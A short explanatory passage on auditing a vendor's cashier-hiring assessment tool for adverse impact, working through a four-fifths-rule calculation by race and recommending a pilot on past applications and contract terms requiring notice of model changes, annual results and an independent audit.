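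The supermarket should first ask for the results for cashiers at a minimum score of 70. Suppose the vendor replies that 360 of 900 white applicants and 87 of 300 black applicants reached that score. The selection rates are 40% and 29%, so the impact ratio is 0.725. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, since z is about 3.4. The tool could therefore fail the four-fifths rule for cashiers even if every detail of the summary is accurate.

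If the vendor won't provide those figures, the supermarket can ask to run the tool on last year's cashier applications before signing, provided the law allows it to use them that way. It would learn how the current version treats people like its own applicants. It could also check whether the people it hired last year who scored well turned out to be good cashiers. The contract should then require the vendor to give notice before changing the model, supply the supermarket's own results every year, and cooperate with an auditor the supermarket chooses.
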